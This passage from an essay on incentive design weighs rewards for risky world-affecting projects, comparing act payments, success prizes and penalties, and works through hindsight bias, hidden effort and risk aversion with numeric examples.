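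The reader considered capping rewards, so that someone who saved the world would get about as much as others who had been very helpful. If the two rewards are equal (S = *s*), the person stands aside, because their reward then depends only on the chance that anyone survives. But a low cap gives selfish people little reason to make large sacrifices. The reader thought that ideal incentives would have to include punishment, since otherwise people could pursue an enormous impact without worrying much about whether it was good or bad.

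Another reader objected to any scheme meant to make someone's life go badly. As an alternative, everyone could start with one unit of influence over the future and lose some of it for endangering others. A person whose acts destroyed two thirds of possible futures would keep a third of a unit. No one's influence could fall below zero, and survivors could impose the penalty in the futures that remain.

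But the first reader replied that it would fail for risks that come from ignorance about how the world works. Suppose a plan depends on an unproved claim about how some technology behaves, and the planner gives the claim a 20% chance of being true. The plan saves nearly every possible future if the claim is true and destroys nearly all of them if it is false. Survivors will most likely find that the claim was true and conclude that the plan endangered hardly anyone. The planner would then keep nearly a full unit, even though, on the evidence available when the planner acted, the plan had an 80% chance of killing everyone.

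The survivors are reasoning like an agent who updates on a digit of pi and then ignores the cases in which the digit was different. To discourage the plan, they have to judge it by the 20% chance that was reasonable at the time. The first reader therefore proposed basing rewards on the expected value that a person's evidence and arguments justified, so that overconfident people would not get larger rewards.

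### What a judge can know afterwards

Knowing an act's outcome makes it hard to estimate what the act was worth beforehand. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. A judge with this bias can turn an act payment back into a success prize.

For example, suppose the project with a 10% chance of a $200 benefit and a 10% chance of a $300 harm succeeds. Looking back, the judge decides that it had a 60% chance of success and only a 2% chance of harm, so the judge values the act at 0.60 × 200 − 0.02 × 300 = $114 and pays that amount. An actor who foresees this expects 0.10 × 114 = $11.40, which is more than the $10 cost, so the harmful project is attractive again, even though the judge sincerely intends to pay only for expected value.

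One remedy is to have someone estimate the project's value before it starts and base the payment on that estimate. Another is to show the judge only records from before the outcome. Both are harder when nobody expected a reward, because nobody had a reason to keep the records.

Judges also need to know what the actor knew. People who hope for a reward have a motive to claim later that they foresaw the benefits and had good grounds for dismissing the risks. A judge could rely on public evidence instead, but would miss some of the best projects. Suppose most people give the harmless $10 project a 4% chance of success, while a specialist correctly gives it 20%. A judge who relies on the public estimate will put the expected benefit at only $8 and won't cover the cost. A prize of $100 on success has an expected value of $20 to the specialist, who will go ahead. People who share the public view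 won't, because they expect only $4 from the prize.

The prize also attracts anyone who wrongly believes that the chance is 20%. If it is really 4%, this person loses $6 on average and the payer gains $4. When a project can't hurt anyone else, the payer can let overconfident people go ahead, because they bear the losses from their own mistakes. But if the project may do great harm to others, the people who attempt it bear only part of the loss, so the payer needs some independent judgement of the risk.

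Outcome payments also help when effort is hard to observe. Suppose the actor can do a careless version of the project that looks the same but costs only $2 and has a 2% chance of success. An act payment of $10 makes the careless version $8 more profitable than the careful one. With a prize of $150 for success, careful work has an expected profit of $5 and careless work only $1. So if a payer can judge how dangerous a project was but not how carefully it was done, it makes sense to rule out projects that were too dangerous to attempt and pay for success among the rest.

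However, a prize for success leaves the actor with most of the risk. In a common model of risk aversion, the utility of money is the logarithm of total wealth. An actor with $50 would then need a prize of about $333 to spend $10 on a 10% chance of success, which is more than the project's $200 benefit. An actor with $1,000 would need only about $105. A wealthy investor could pay the poorer actor's $10 in exchange for the right to the prize, which is much of the appeal of an impact market. But the investor would then have the same motive as the actor to back harmful gambles, and could afford to back many more of them.
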